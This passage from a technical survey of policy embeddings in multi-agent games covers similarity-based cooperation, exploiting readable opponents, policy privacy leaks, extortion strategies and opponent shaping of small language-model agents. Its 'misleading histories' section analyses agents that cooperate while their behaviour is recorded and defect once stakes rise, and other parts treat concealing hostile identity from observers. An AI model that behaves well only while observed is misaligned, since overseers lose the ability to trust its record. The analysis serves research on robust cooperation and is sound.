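An example in the paper's appendix shows how hard this can be to achieve. Each policy assigns a probability of cooperating to every perceived difference from 0 to K. The distance between two policies is the average gap between these probabilities, and each agent perceives it with noise spread evenly between 0 and ε, where ε is smaller than K. Suppose both agents' probability of cooperating falls in a straight line, from 1 at no difference to 0 at a difference of a (with a larger than ε). If cooperating gives the other player G points, this is an equilibrium exactly when

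1 + aK/ε ≤ G

When the policies are identical, the agents only perceive differences between 0 and ε. An agent can therefore deviate by defecting more only in that range. The distance averages these extra defections over the whole range up to K, which makes the change look smaller. Its partner can compensate by reacting more steeply, with a smaller a, but will then defect more often because of noise alone. With the payoffs of the running example, a can be at most 2ε/K, so two agents of this kind cooperate with each other at most 1 − K/4 of the time, or 75% if K is 1.

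The same dilution would occur if an embedding averaged over many test inputs and only a few resembled those in the real game. In the extreme case, the distance gives no weight to the inputs that matter, so the deviation is undetectable.

### Vectors that describe responses to vectors

If each agent acts on the other's vector, each vector has to describe how its agent responds to the other vector, which makes the two vectors circularly defined. Including sample vectors in the test inputs avoids this, because the encoder can then represent each agent's rule for responding to vectors instead of its action in the current game.

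In the smallest example, a vector is a single letter, C or D. The host asks each policy what it would do if the other agent's vector were C, and the answer becomes that policy's own vector. There are four possible policies:

| Policy | Sees C | Sees D | Its vector | Payoff against a matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the vector | Cooperate | Defect | C | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | C | 3 |
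| Always defect | Defect | Defect | D | 1 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate | D | 1 |

Two matchers both have the vector C, so they cooperate. Neither gains by switching, so one letter is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

But cooperation depends on which question the host asks. Suppose it asks what each policy would do on seeing D. Two matchers would then each see the vector D and defect. An unconditional cooperator and a matcher would still cooperate, but the matcher could switch to always defecting without changing its vector, and earn 4. No cooperating pair is an equilibrium under this question, because at least one of the agents sees C, and its vector doesn't show how it responds to C, so it can defect without changing its vector.

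The experiments in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* use a version of this approach for neural networks. The difference function compares the two networks' outputs on random inputs, which include random values of the difference signal itself, so it can compute the true difference before either agent has received a signal.

The programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied instead avoid the circularity by judging a possible opponent on what it would do if it knew for certain whom it was facing. In the actual game the opponent has only a partial view, so it may act differently. Duclaux and colleagues note that programs that cooperate only with proven cooperators therefore lose the protection against exploitation they have under full transparency.

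A learned encoder is also hard to train, because it has to train on policies that respond to its vectors, and those policies can't learn useful responses until the vectors are informative. If the encoder later changes, a policy that had learned to cooperate with certain vectors may fail to cooperate when the same policies are encoded differently. The simplest solution is probably to train early versions of both together, then freeze the encoder before training the final policies. But a frozen encoder gives owners a fixed target when they search for deviations it can't detect, so the host would need to keep some of the test inputs secret.

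### Judging partners by their past actions

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population whose members keep meeting new partners. Before each game, an agent sees only k actions drawn at random from its partner's past. A few agents follow fixed strategies whatever the payoffs, and the rest maximise their long-run payoff using strategies that depend only on what they see about the partner.

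The results depend on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or a defector. In the first case, under mild conditions, the only equilibrium is for all the payoff-maximising agents to defect, however many actions they see. This holds even though a long record would identify constant defectors almost perfectly, because agents do best to defect against partners who are likely to cooperate, and those are the partners with good records. A good record therefore brings no reward, and an agent that always defects does better than the rest.

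If defecting gains an agent more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can be an equilibrium when each agent sees k ≥ 2 of its partner's past actions. Agents cooperate after seeing no defections, sometimes defect after seeing one, and always defect after seeing two or more. If nobody reacted to a single defection, an agent could defect on a small fraction ε of occasions and rarely be punished, because the chance of a partner seeing two defections would be only about ε². If everyone reacted to a single defection, each one would provoke about k more, and defection would spread through the population.

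The running example is on the boundary because defecting gains exactly 1 point in either case. Cooperation is an equilibrium there, but only defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it survives when a small group of agents switches strategy together.

Part of the difficulty is that a list of actions doesn't show why an agent defected, so punishing a defector damages an agent's record as much as exploiting a cooperator does. Heller and Mohlin therefore also consider agents that see what the partner's past opponents did. When these agents see at least two past games, cooperation is an equilibrium if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is less than half the cooperator's loss. The running example meets this condition, since the defector gains 1 and the cooperator loses 3.

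Cooperation can be an equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma if agents see only how the partner acted towards opponents who cooperated. Hiding the other games helps because agents can then punish defectors without harming their own records. More transparency therefore doesn't always make cooperation easier. (Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether it can also remove equilibria in their framework.)

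An embedding could apply the same filter by describing how an agent treats cooperators and leaving out how it treats defectors. The one-letter vector does this when the host asks about C. It gives matchers and unconditional cooperators the same letter, so a reader can't tell which agents it could safely exploit.

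## When does an embedding let its reader exploit the agent it describes?

A reader that could identify the unconditional cooperators would defect against them, as it did in the ten-round games. This use of an embedding is easiest to study in zero-sum games, because cooperation plays no part in them.

During training, the reader plays many opponents, sees each one's vector, and learns which actions earn the most for each vector. When it meets a new opponent whose vector lies near familiar ones, it can respond well from the first move. This works only if the opponent's policy has a weakness that the vector reveals.

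### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The reader wins 1 point from its opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose that half of the opponents play heads 60% of the time and the other half play heads 40% of the time. A reader that doesn't know which type it faces averages 0 in the first round, whatever it plays. A reader that knows can play the more likely side, which wins 60% of the time and earns 0.2 a round. If a signal gives the correct type with probability r, acting on it earns

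0.2r − 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2(2r − 1)

That is 0.1 a round at r = 0.75, and nothing at r = 0.5.

The reader can also learn the type by watching, without giving up any points here, because it sees the opponent's moves whatever it plays itself. But this is slow. A guess based on the first move is right 60% of the time, and it takes 11 moves before a guess based on the majority of them is right 75% of the time. However long they play, a reader that learns only by watching ends up 5 points behind one that knew the type from the start, which is as much as the informed reader earns in 25 rounds.

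An opponent that plays heads exactly half the time is following the equilibrium policy and loses nothing if another agent reads its embedding. Its exploitability is zero, compared with 0.2 for the 60% player. A small bias also loses little, at most 0.02 a round for an opponent that plays heads 51% of the time.

Equilibrium play protects an agent if the reader knows its policy, but not if the reader knows its random draws or private information. A reader that knew the seed of the opponent's random number generator could predict every move and win 1 point a round. An equilibrium poker player is safe if its opponent knows how often it bluffs with each card, but not if the opponent knows which card it is holding. An encoder given only the public betting can't reveal more about the card than the betting does, and equilibrium play already accounts for that. An encoder given the modelled agent's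 own observations could reveal the card.

### Exploiting poker players from their vectors

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether embeddings reveal how exploitable a policy is. They used a linear predictor to estimate, from one player's embedding, how much a best-responding opponent would win. With embeddings from the weight autoencoder, the predictor did worse than guessing the average, with 4.5% more error in Kuhn poker and 4.9% more in Leduc. With vectors from neural population learning, where one shared network plays every policy, its error was 19.3% lower than guessing the average in Kuhn and 79.5% lower in Leduc. The Leduc result is less impressive than it looks because the shared network's policies were all about equally exploitable, so guessing their average gave a squared error of only 0.035, compared with 1.44 for the random networks.

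In a second test, a network received an opponent's vector and had to play well against that opponent without any practice games. The table compares its winnings with those of a network trained on random vectors and with the maximum possible.

| Opponents and their vectors | Game | True vectors | Random vectors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-network policies, population vectors | Kuhn | 0.085 | 0.038 | 0.179 |
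| Shared-network policies, population vectors | Leduc | 0.260 | 0.080 | 0.924 |
| Random networks, weight autoencoder | Kuhn | 0.472 | 0.412 | 0.485 |
| Random networks, weight autoencoder | Leduc | 2.124 | 2.292 | 3.172 |

In Leduc, the population vectors gave the responder about a fifth of the possible improvement over random vectors. Even this gain is uncertain, because the result with random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.113 over three runs. Against the random networks in Leduc, a responder with meaningless vectors won 72% of the maximum. Random players apparently share so many mistakes that one general strategy exploits most of them, and the weight embeddings did not improve on it.

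The result for the shared network doesn't extend to arbitrary agents. Wang and colleagues created the network's policies by blending the vectors of two agents from a population of 25, so all the opponents belonged to one family. An agent trained elsewhere has no such vector, and even the nearest vector might produce different play.

A third experiment used embeddings inferred from play, which any agent can have. The reader had a library of 450 agents with known results against one another, and chose one to play each of 50 new opponents. It estimated how well each library agent would do from that agent's results against similar opponents. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, this earned 0.351, compared with 0.343 for always sending the agent with the best average and 0.538 for the best possible choices. In Leduc it earned 0.935, compared with 0.923 and 1.899. The reader thus gained only 4% of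 the possible improvement over always sending the best average agent in Liar's Dice and 1% in Leduc, although the same encoder could identify the right agent from 500 in Liar's Dice 89.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that these embeddings contain enough information to recognise an opponent but not enough to exploit it.

The encoders' success at predicting payoffs for pairs of policies doesn't contradict this. The linear predictor adds a score for one player to a score for the other, so it ranks the possible responses in the same order against every opponent. It can be accurate simply because strong policies do well against most opponents.

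A more flexible reader might still get more out of the same vectors. Wang and colleagues tried training a better similarity measure. It didn't help, but it was also linear. In earlier experiments, wrestling and soccer agents did better against new opponents when they had embeddings, and these agents had learned how to respond to the vectors instead of choosing from a library by similarity.

### What else a policy gives away

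A policy can also reveal an agent's training environment and goal. Either could help an exploiter, for instance by suggesting which situations the agent has never practised. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learned to walk around obstacles to a goal. It still took the same detour after the obstacles were removed, because its policy had memorised the map.

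They then tried to recover floor plans from the policies of simulated navigation robots. The attacker could query a robot's policy for any situation but could not see its weights. A search program proposed maps, computed the best policy for each, kept the maps whose policies best matched the robot's responses, and recombined them. On 20 maps of 7 by 7 squares, it correctly classified 95.83% of squares as wall or free space when the robot's policy gave action probabilities, and 89.55% when it gave only a single action. Random search reached 68.55% and 61.31%, so a good part of each map was easy to guess.

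In a second attack, the attacker had a list of five to nine settings in which the agent might have trained, such as different levels of road friction. It trained its own policies in each setting, recorded how well they did in all the others, and trained a classifier to identify a policy's training setting from those results. The classifier identified the right setting for 81% to 94% of new policies. Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that policies that generalise well should leak less because they depend less on the details of their training.

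Both attacks need the kind of access that a host grants when it encodes a policy from its outputs on test inputs. An embedding of a few numbers would probably leak less than unlimited queries to the policy. But training an encoder to predict payoffs or actions doesn't prevent the embedding from also storing information that an attacker could use.

Rewards are hard to hide because an agent has to pursue them. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) attacked agents in 24 small grid worlds using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make a policy optimal. Most of the agents had trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much a small change in the data can affect the result. The reconstructed rewards were no further from the true ones under strict privacy settings than with no protection.

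This may be partly because the attack was imperfect even without protection, since many different rewards can explain the same policy. Differential privacy also guarantees only that two similar reward functions are hard to tell apart, so an agent can satisfy it while walking straight towards the largest reward on the map.

Agents based on language models leak information in similar ways. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines models trained on problems that a program can mark. Changes in a model's behaviour revealed which prompts it had trained on, although less reliably for prompts it had already mastered. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), research agents leaked information through their search queries. Training them for task performance alone made the leaks considerably worse within 20 steps, while training that also penalised leaks improved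 both privacy and performance.

### What hiding costs

The simplest defence is to play closer to equilibrium, but that means giving up chances to exploit others. In matching pennies, a player who wins when the coins differ can exploit ordinary opponents who play tails 60% of the time. Always playing heads earns it 0.2 a round on average against them but loses 1 a round to a perfect reader. Playing heads half the time at random earns 0 on average against everyone. Always playing heads is therefore better as long as fewer than one in six opponents are perfect readers.

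In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional cooperator is exploitable because it never retaliates, so unpredictability helps only if it makes retaliation possible. If the cooperator answers each defection by defecting with probability s in the next round, the reader gains 1 point by defecting and then loses 3s points on average. In a long game, the reader gains nothing by defecting once s reaches 1/3. This deters the reader only if it knows about the retaliation, so an agent that retaliates has a reason to let others see that it does.

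Another defence is to imitate ordinary players. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) studies a hostile player that must win a game while looking like an average player. It measures how far the hostile player stands out by the KL divergence, D, between that player's games and an average player's. The probability that an average player would produce n such games by chance shrinks roughly as exp(−nD), so concealment gets harder with every game an observer sees. If a player who chooses heads 60% of the time hides among players who choose it half the time, D is 0.02 a round. The chance that one of these ordinary players shows at least 60% heads is at most 0.13 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 200.

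Karabag and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the hostile player can be sure of winning. In their pursuit example, an average evader waits at a busy intersection 80% of the time. The hostile evader blends in by waiting there 74% of the time if the pursuer is also stuck. If the pursuer is one block away and free to move, waiting would be dangerous, so the hostile evader never does it, even though this looks suspicious.

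The observer can also make hiding harder. In another example, a server tries to identify clients that want to overload it. By choosing which requests to accept, it can steer clients into situations where hostile and ordinary ones behave differently. Choosing requests this way identified hostile clients more accurately than accepting them at random.

An agent can also train to keep a particular secret. In Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, an agent called Alice knows which of two places is the goal, and another agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching Alice. Alice's training maximises

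E[reward] + β I(A; G | S)

where I(A; G | S) is the information that Alice's action A carries about the goal G for someone who can see the state S. A negative β penalises giving the goal away, and a positive β rewards it.

With the goals in the two top corners of a grid, the hiding version of Alice walked straight up for as long as possible before turning. This cost nothing, because the route was no longer than any other. Bob, who summarised Alice's moves in a single number, took about 30% longer than when Alice was trained to share the goal. (Without either kind of training, Bob's time was closer to the sharing case.)

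In a second game, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She and Bob each needed a key to open the correct door, and Bob started closer to the doors. Alice could take a key that fitted only one door, which revealed her goal, or a master key on the longer route. When she took the shortest route, Bob arrived first or tied in nearly every game. In about half of the training runs, the version of Alice trained to hide her goal learned to fetch the master key, and in those runs Bob arrived first or tied in far fewer than half of the games. The longer route helped Alice because Bob, the reader, was competing for the same goal.

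A policy can reveal a secret even if the secret is left out of its input. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, give the example of a program that assigns shifts without seeing employees' medical records. Its assignments can still reveal who is ill if illness affects availability. They instead penalise the information that an action carries about the secret. This limits what any observer can learn about the secret from that action, even an observer that knows the whole policy and has unlimited computing power. It also limits what an embedding computed from that action could contain about the secret.

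Limiting what each action reveals does little against an encoder that reads whole episodes. In matching pennies, one move gives only 0.03 of the 1 bit needed to be certain whether the opponent is the 60% or the 40% type, but a few hundred moves make it almost certain. Cundy and Ermon also derive a stricter penalty that covers the entire trajectory.

*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, whose wording can give away private facts even when judges find no disclosure. The agents train on pairs of "twin worlds" and earn more reward when an observer can't tell from their behaviour which world they are in. Training removed the leaks that the judges had missed, and the agents could still shop and send messages successfully.

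Fan, Wattenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs*, propose a general definition of behavioural privacy. Suppose that two policies, π₁ and π₂, come from training sets that differ in a single record. Training is private if

D_α(P(τ | π₁) ‖ P(τ | π₂)) ≤ β

for every such pair. D_α is the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, P(τ | π) is the distribution of trajectories under a policy, and β here is the privacy limit. The definition protects the training data, so a policy can satisfy it and still be easy to exploit.

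Fan and colleagues also sketch a proof that private training must lose reward at least proportional to (1 − γ)/β, where γ is the discount factor. This can't be right for very small β, because an agent that ignores its training data satisfies the definition with β = 0 and loses only a finite amount of reward. Stricter privacy probably does reduce reward more in most tasks, but the sketch doesn't establish by how much.

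### Disclosing enough to deter defection

An agent that hides everything is safe from readers but can't use its policy to earn their cooperation. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, let each agent again cooperate unless the embedding flags the other as a defector. If the embedding flags rule-followers with probability f and constant defectors with probability f + δ, then δ measures how visible defection is. The earlier condition, 3q − 2f ≥ 1 with q = f + δ, becomes

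f ≥ 1 − 3δ

If δ is at least 1/3, no false alarms are needed and both agents can earn 3. If δ is smaller, the agents keep to the rule only when false alarms are so common that they already defect much of the time and have less to gain by always defecting. Each agent earns 3 − 2f, which is then at most 1 + 6δ. This limit is 1.6 points when δ = 0.1 and 1 point, the same as for mutual defection, when δ = 0.

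Cooperation therefore depends on whether the agents hide the difference between cooperating and defecting. Alice could hide a goal's location without affecting δ. But if two agents trained to make their cooperative and uncooperative versions indistinguishable, δ would fall to zero and they would lose the deterrent.

Agents can disclose a similarity score instead of a full vector. This reveals less while keeping δ high, since the score can sustain cooperation without describing either policy. The score can also be harmless in matching pennies. A reader that plays heads half the time differs by 10 percentage points from both a player that plays heads 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time, so it can't tell from the score which one it faces.

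This protection disappears if the reader can ask for more comparisons. A comparison with a policy that always plays heads would distinguish the two opponents, because one differs from it by 40 points and the other by 60. If the score is the distance between two embeddings of 100 numbers, the reader can work out the whole vector from 101 well-chosen comparisons. The host should therefore release only one score, for the two policies that are about to play.

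The one-letter vector shows that an agent cooperates with cooperators, but not what it does to defectors. Suppose a fraction m of the agents with the letter C are matchers, which defect on a reader whose own letter is D, and the rest always cooperate. A reader that always defects earns 4 − 3m on average, compared with 3 for cooperating, so it should cooperate if m is at least 1/3. The matchers then protect the unconditional cooperators, as long as readers can't tell the two apart.

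If m is below 1/3, readers do better by defecting on everyone with the letter C. A matcher that could prove it retaliates would then raise its payoff from 1 to 3. Its proof would also reveal the unconditional cooperators, but readers already defect on them.

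## When can an agent exploit those who read it?

If a reader always plays a best response, an agent that expects to face it can predict its replies and choose a policy accordingly. In the earlier formula, the value of information was never negative because the opponents' policies were fixed. When the other agent chooses its policy with the reader in mind, the reader can end up worse off than if it had no embedding.

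### Never yielding in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used these payoffs:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Go straight** | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

If neither driver can read the other, in one equilibrium each goes straight with probability 1/7 and earns about 1.86 points on average. If one driver sees an accurate embedding of the other before moving, and the other knows this, the visible driver can adopt a policy of always going straight. The reader's best response is to swerve and take 1 point instead of −5, so the visible driver earns 3. The reader would have done better without the embedding, provided the other driver knew that the reader didn't have it.

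Never yielding is risky if some readers misread the vector or ignore it. If the reader swerves with probability r, never yielding earns 3r − 5(1 − r) = 8r − 5. A driver who visibly swerves earns 1, because the reader then goes straight, so never yielding is better if r is above 3/4. If both drivers commit to going straight before either sees the other's vector, they crash.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

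An agent whose policy is visible can also demand most of the gains from cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012) showed how in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, using slightly different payoffs from the running example. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1, but defecting on a cooperator gives 5 instead of 4.

Their example is a policy that remembers one round. The second column below gives its probability of cooperating after each outcome. The third gives that probability minus the policy's current move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In the last column, x is the extortioner's payoff in the current round and y is the other player's.

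| Extortioner's move, other's move | Probability of cooperating next | Change | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 26 times the change. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column must then average zero too, so the two players' average scores satisfy

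(extortioner's score − 1) = 3 × (other's score − 1)

whatever the other player does. The 3 is the extortion factor. Anything the other player gains above the mutual-defection payoff brings the extortioner three times as much.

The other player's best response is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so it averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the other player averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If the other player always defected, both would average 1. Tit-for-tat would do no better in the long run, because it forces the two scores to be equal, and against the extortioner they can be equal only if both are 1.

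A reader that sees the extortioner's vector can work this out before the first move. A player that learns by trial and error should take longer. Press and Dyson simulated a player that adjusted its policy in small steps to raise its own score against an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 and the other player with 1.59. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the other player's falls towards 1, where it has no reason to cooperate.

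Press and Dyson point out that if the extortioner might revise its policy, the game resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both worse off. Refusing may then bring a better offer. If the extortioner's policy is fixed, refusing only lowers both players' scores. Freezing each policy before encoding it therefore has a drawback for the host, because it makes threats as credible as promises.

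Experiments with people fit this account fairly well. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, some of them extortionate. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, more than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Steering an agent that adapts

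An agent can influence another that doesn't see its whole policy, as long as the other reacts predictably to its recent behaviour. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a robot to block air hockey shots from a robot striker that always aimed away from where the last block was made. The blocker had to learn this rule.

Their method, LILI, treats the other agent's policy as a vector z that stays constant during one interaction and may change before the next. An encoder takes the learning agent's own record of the last interaction and predicts the next z. A decoder has to reconstruct the states and rewards of the next interaction from that prediction. The agent's policy takes z as an input and trains to maximise

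Σᵢ γⁱ E[reward in interaction i]

where γ is a discount factor. Because the sum runs over many interactions, the agent can gain by accepting a lower reward now if that moves the other agent to a z that pays more later.

In a simulated chase, for example, a hidden target sat on a circle and moved one way if the pursuer finished inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. A version of LILI that maximised only the current reward followed the target accurately. Full LILI learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the pursuer's starting point.

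In the hockey game, a blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, a standard learner without embeddings stopped 44%, and LILI stopped 91%. The blocker also earned a bonus for blocks on the left. LILI without influence faced equal numbers of shots to the left, middle and right, whereas full LILI drew 41% of shots to the left. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so LILI could have drawn at most about 50%. Influence raised the average reward from 1.0 to 1.15.

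These opponents followed simple rules that did not account for the blocker's intentions. Xie and colleagues had planned to test full LILI on people but found it too brittle, because it blocked with the edges of its paddle and missed when people shot imperfectly. The version without influence stopped 29 of 40 shots by one expert, compared with 18 for the standard learner.

An agent can be trained to steer another agent's learning in much the same way, which researchers call opponent shaping. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this on pairs of small language models with about two billion parameters each. An ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode and saw only the last round. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to raise its total reward over all five, and saw a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn how its play in one episode changed its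 opponent in the next. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

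In Chicken, two ordinary learners averaged 2 because each run ended with one of them earning 3 and the other 1. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to yield. The shaper made the same commitment as before, but through learning instead of through a vector. Yielding was the opponent's best response, so reading the shaper more accurately wouldn't have helped it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the shaper's opponent failed to learn a best response. The first version has the payoffs of the running example, so extortion can earn at most about 3.67 against a player that responds well. The shaper earned more than that, and its opponent earned far less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. An accurate embedding of the shaper's final policy would have protected the opponent. Both points also hold in matching pennies, where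 choosing heads or tails with equal probability loses nothing on average.

The shaper's extra information doesn't explain these results. When an ordinary learner also received outcome counts from the current episode, both players still earned 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed learner first averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. But when the opponent's action labels were changed, which altered the opponent's initial tendencies, the better-informed learner earned 1 and its opponent 3.

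Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's settings for each game but left most of the ordinary learner's at their defaults. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the shaper's learning rate was also a tenth of its opponent's, so the shaper probably looked more like a fixed policy for the opponent to adapt to. The models chose single-word actions and couldn't negotiate, so the results may not carry over to larger models that can.

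The last two rows show that shaping can also help the other agent. In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together each get a reward of 4, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Most pairs of ordinary learners ended up hunting hares, while the shaper got its opponent to hunt the stag. Whether an agent uses its influence to exploit or to cooperate depends on which gives it more reward.

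### Misleading histories

If the embedding is computed from past play, an agent can cooperate while its play is being recorded and defect later. Suppose that readers cooperate unless the embedding flags the other agent as a defector. The encoder is given n rounds of the running example, and then the agents play one more round in which every payoff is k times as large. An agent that cooperates throughout the record gives up one point per round, or n points in total. In the large round, it can defect on a trusting reader and earn 4k, instead of the k it would get if the embedding had flagged it. It therefore earns more points than an agent that defects throughout if 3k is greater than n. With a 30-round record, the payoffs in the last round have to be more than ten times as large as in the earlier ones.

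More rounds at ordinary stakes require the deceiver to sacrifice more but don't help the encoder detect the deception. The deceiver's record is identical to an honest cooperator's, so the encoder must give both the same vector. The deception is an undetectable deviation unless the record includes some high-stakes rounds. Future games can still deter it. If m ordinary rounds follow and the defection leads to mutual defection in all of them, the deceiver gains k once and then loses 2 points a round, so honesty is at least as good if k is no more than 2m.

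An agent that knows the encoder can predict the reader's moves as well as hide a defection. Suppose the reader in matching pennies wins when the two sides match, and plays whichever side its opponent has shown most often in the last 11 rounds. An opponent that knows this rule can work out the reader's next move and win every round by playing the other side. This works because the reader responds deterministically to a history that its opponent controls. The opponent ends up alternating runs of six heads and six tails, so an encoder that only counts moves would give it the same vector as an equilibrium player, which wins nothing on average.

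An opponent can mislead an encoder unintentionally if its behaviour is unlike anything in the training data. The encoder still produces a vector, and the reader may respond as if it faced the familiar policy whose vector is nearest. A variational encoder outputs a distribution over possible vectors, but that distribution won't necessarily widen for an unfamiliar opponent, because the encoder was never trained to widen it.

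Poker shows how costly the wrong response can be. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, computed approximate best responses to several poker programs and then played each response against the other programs as well. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand for strategies aimed at one very weak program, A60. (A player that folds every hand loses 750.)

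| Strategy | Against A60 | Against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 to −305 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −45 to +63 |
| Near-equilibrium play | +93 | 0 to +123 |

### Responding safely to an uncertain embedding

The middle row of the table is a compromise that assumes the model of the opponent may be wrong. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes it as an equilibrium of an enlarged game. A hidden chance move comes first. With probability p, the opponent must play the modelled policy, σ_fix. Otherwise it plays freely and knows that it is free, but the reader doesn't. The reader's policy is then a best response to the mixture

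p · σ_fix + (1 − p) · σ*

where σ* is itself a best response to the reader. The result is a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is a full best response to the model.

In matching pennies, suppose that the embedding describes an opponent that plays heads 60% of the time. If the reader plays heads with probability h, where h is at least 1/2, its expected payoff in the enlarged game is

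0.2p(2h − 1) − (1 − p)(2h − 1) = (1.2p − 1)(2h − 1)

The reader should therefore always play heads if p is above 5/6 and each side half the time if p is lower. In poker the change is more gradual. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small part of the winnings against the modelled opponent often made the response much harder to exploit. They also proved that no other strategy with the same worst-case loss does better against the model.

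How much an agent's winnings fall depends on how strict the limit is. Johanson and colleagues chose p to keep the worst-case loss near 100, which reduced winnings against A60 by almost three quarters. Against three similar programs that played close to equilibrium, the hedged responses won about as much as the full ones. Against PsOpti4, an older near-equilibrium program, the hedged response won 85, while the full response won 137.

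*Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to policy embeddings. Its method, GSCU, learns the embeddings in advance and trains one network to respond to any of them. During play, it maintains a probability distribution over the current opponent's embedding. A bandit algorithm then selects between the network's greedy response and a fixed conservative policy, choosing more often whichever has produced better results. Fu and colleagues derive a better guarantee for this than for always using either one. But the bandit can only learn that the greedy response loses by trying it, and an opponent could lose on purpose for a while to make the bandit choose that response more often.

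A guarantee that covers the whole match limits this kind of damage. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) presents an algorithm that mixes equilibrium play with a strategy learned during the match. The learned strategy starts with a very small weight, which doubles each time the evidence shows that equilibrium play has missed enough winnings. In symmetric zero-sum games, the expected loss stays below a constant however long the match lasts, while winnings from a fixed weak opponent can grow in proportion to the match's length. The proof requires an equilibrium that uses every action, but if the equilibrium leaves some out, the algorithm can use only the remaining actions.

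The guarantee delays exploitation. With the constants in the proof, a reader in a 10,000-round match of matching pennies would give the learned strategy a weight of 0.4% at first. Against an opponent that plays heads 60% of the time, that weight would take about 4,700 rounds to double. The proof's settings are probably too cautious for practical use. In Müller and colleagues' tests on Kuhn poker, the algorithm began to exploit two weak opponents within 1,000 rounds and didn't lose money to either of the other algorithms.

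Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead check each response before playing it:

- The agent counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a tendency as real only when a confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium play.
- It models the opponent with the smallest deviation that the interval allows, and computes restricted Nash responses for several values of p.
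- It calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win against each response it considers, and plays only one that stays within a set budget.

The last calculation doesn't use the model of the opponent, so a misleading history can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its expected loss per hand above the budget. Against one opponent in Leduc poker, a response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. With the same data, a method that mixed equilibrium play with a best response exceeded its budget more than thirteenfold.

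This safety also has drawbacks. The 60% heads player would never count as exploitable, because its bias is no larger than the 10-point margin. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had confirmed any weakness. The exact check requires a game small enough to search completely.

### Retaliation and its price

These methods all fall back on equilibrium play, which is safe in zero-sum games. In Chicken, the policy with the best guaranteed payoff is to swerve, which benefits a driver that never yields. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is to always defect, which gives up any chance of cooperation. A reader in these games needs a way to make exploitation unprofitable.

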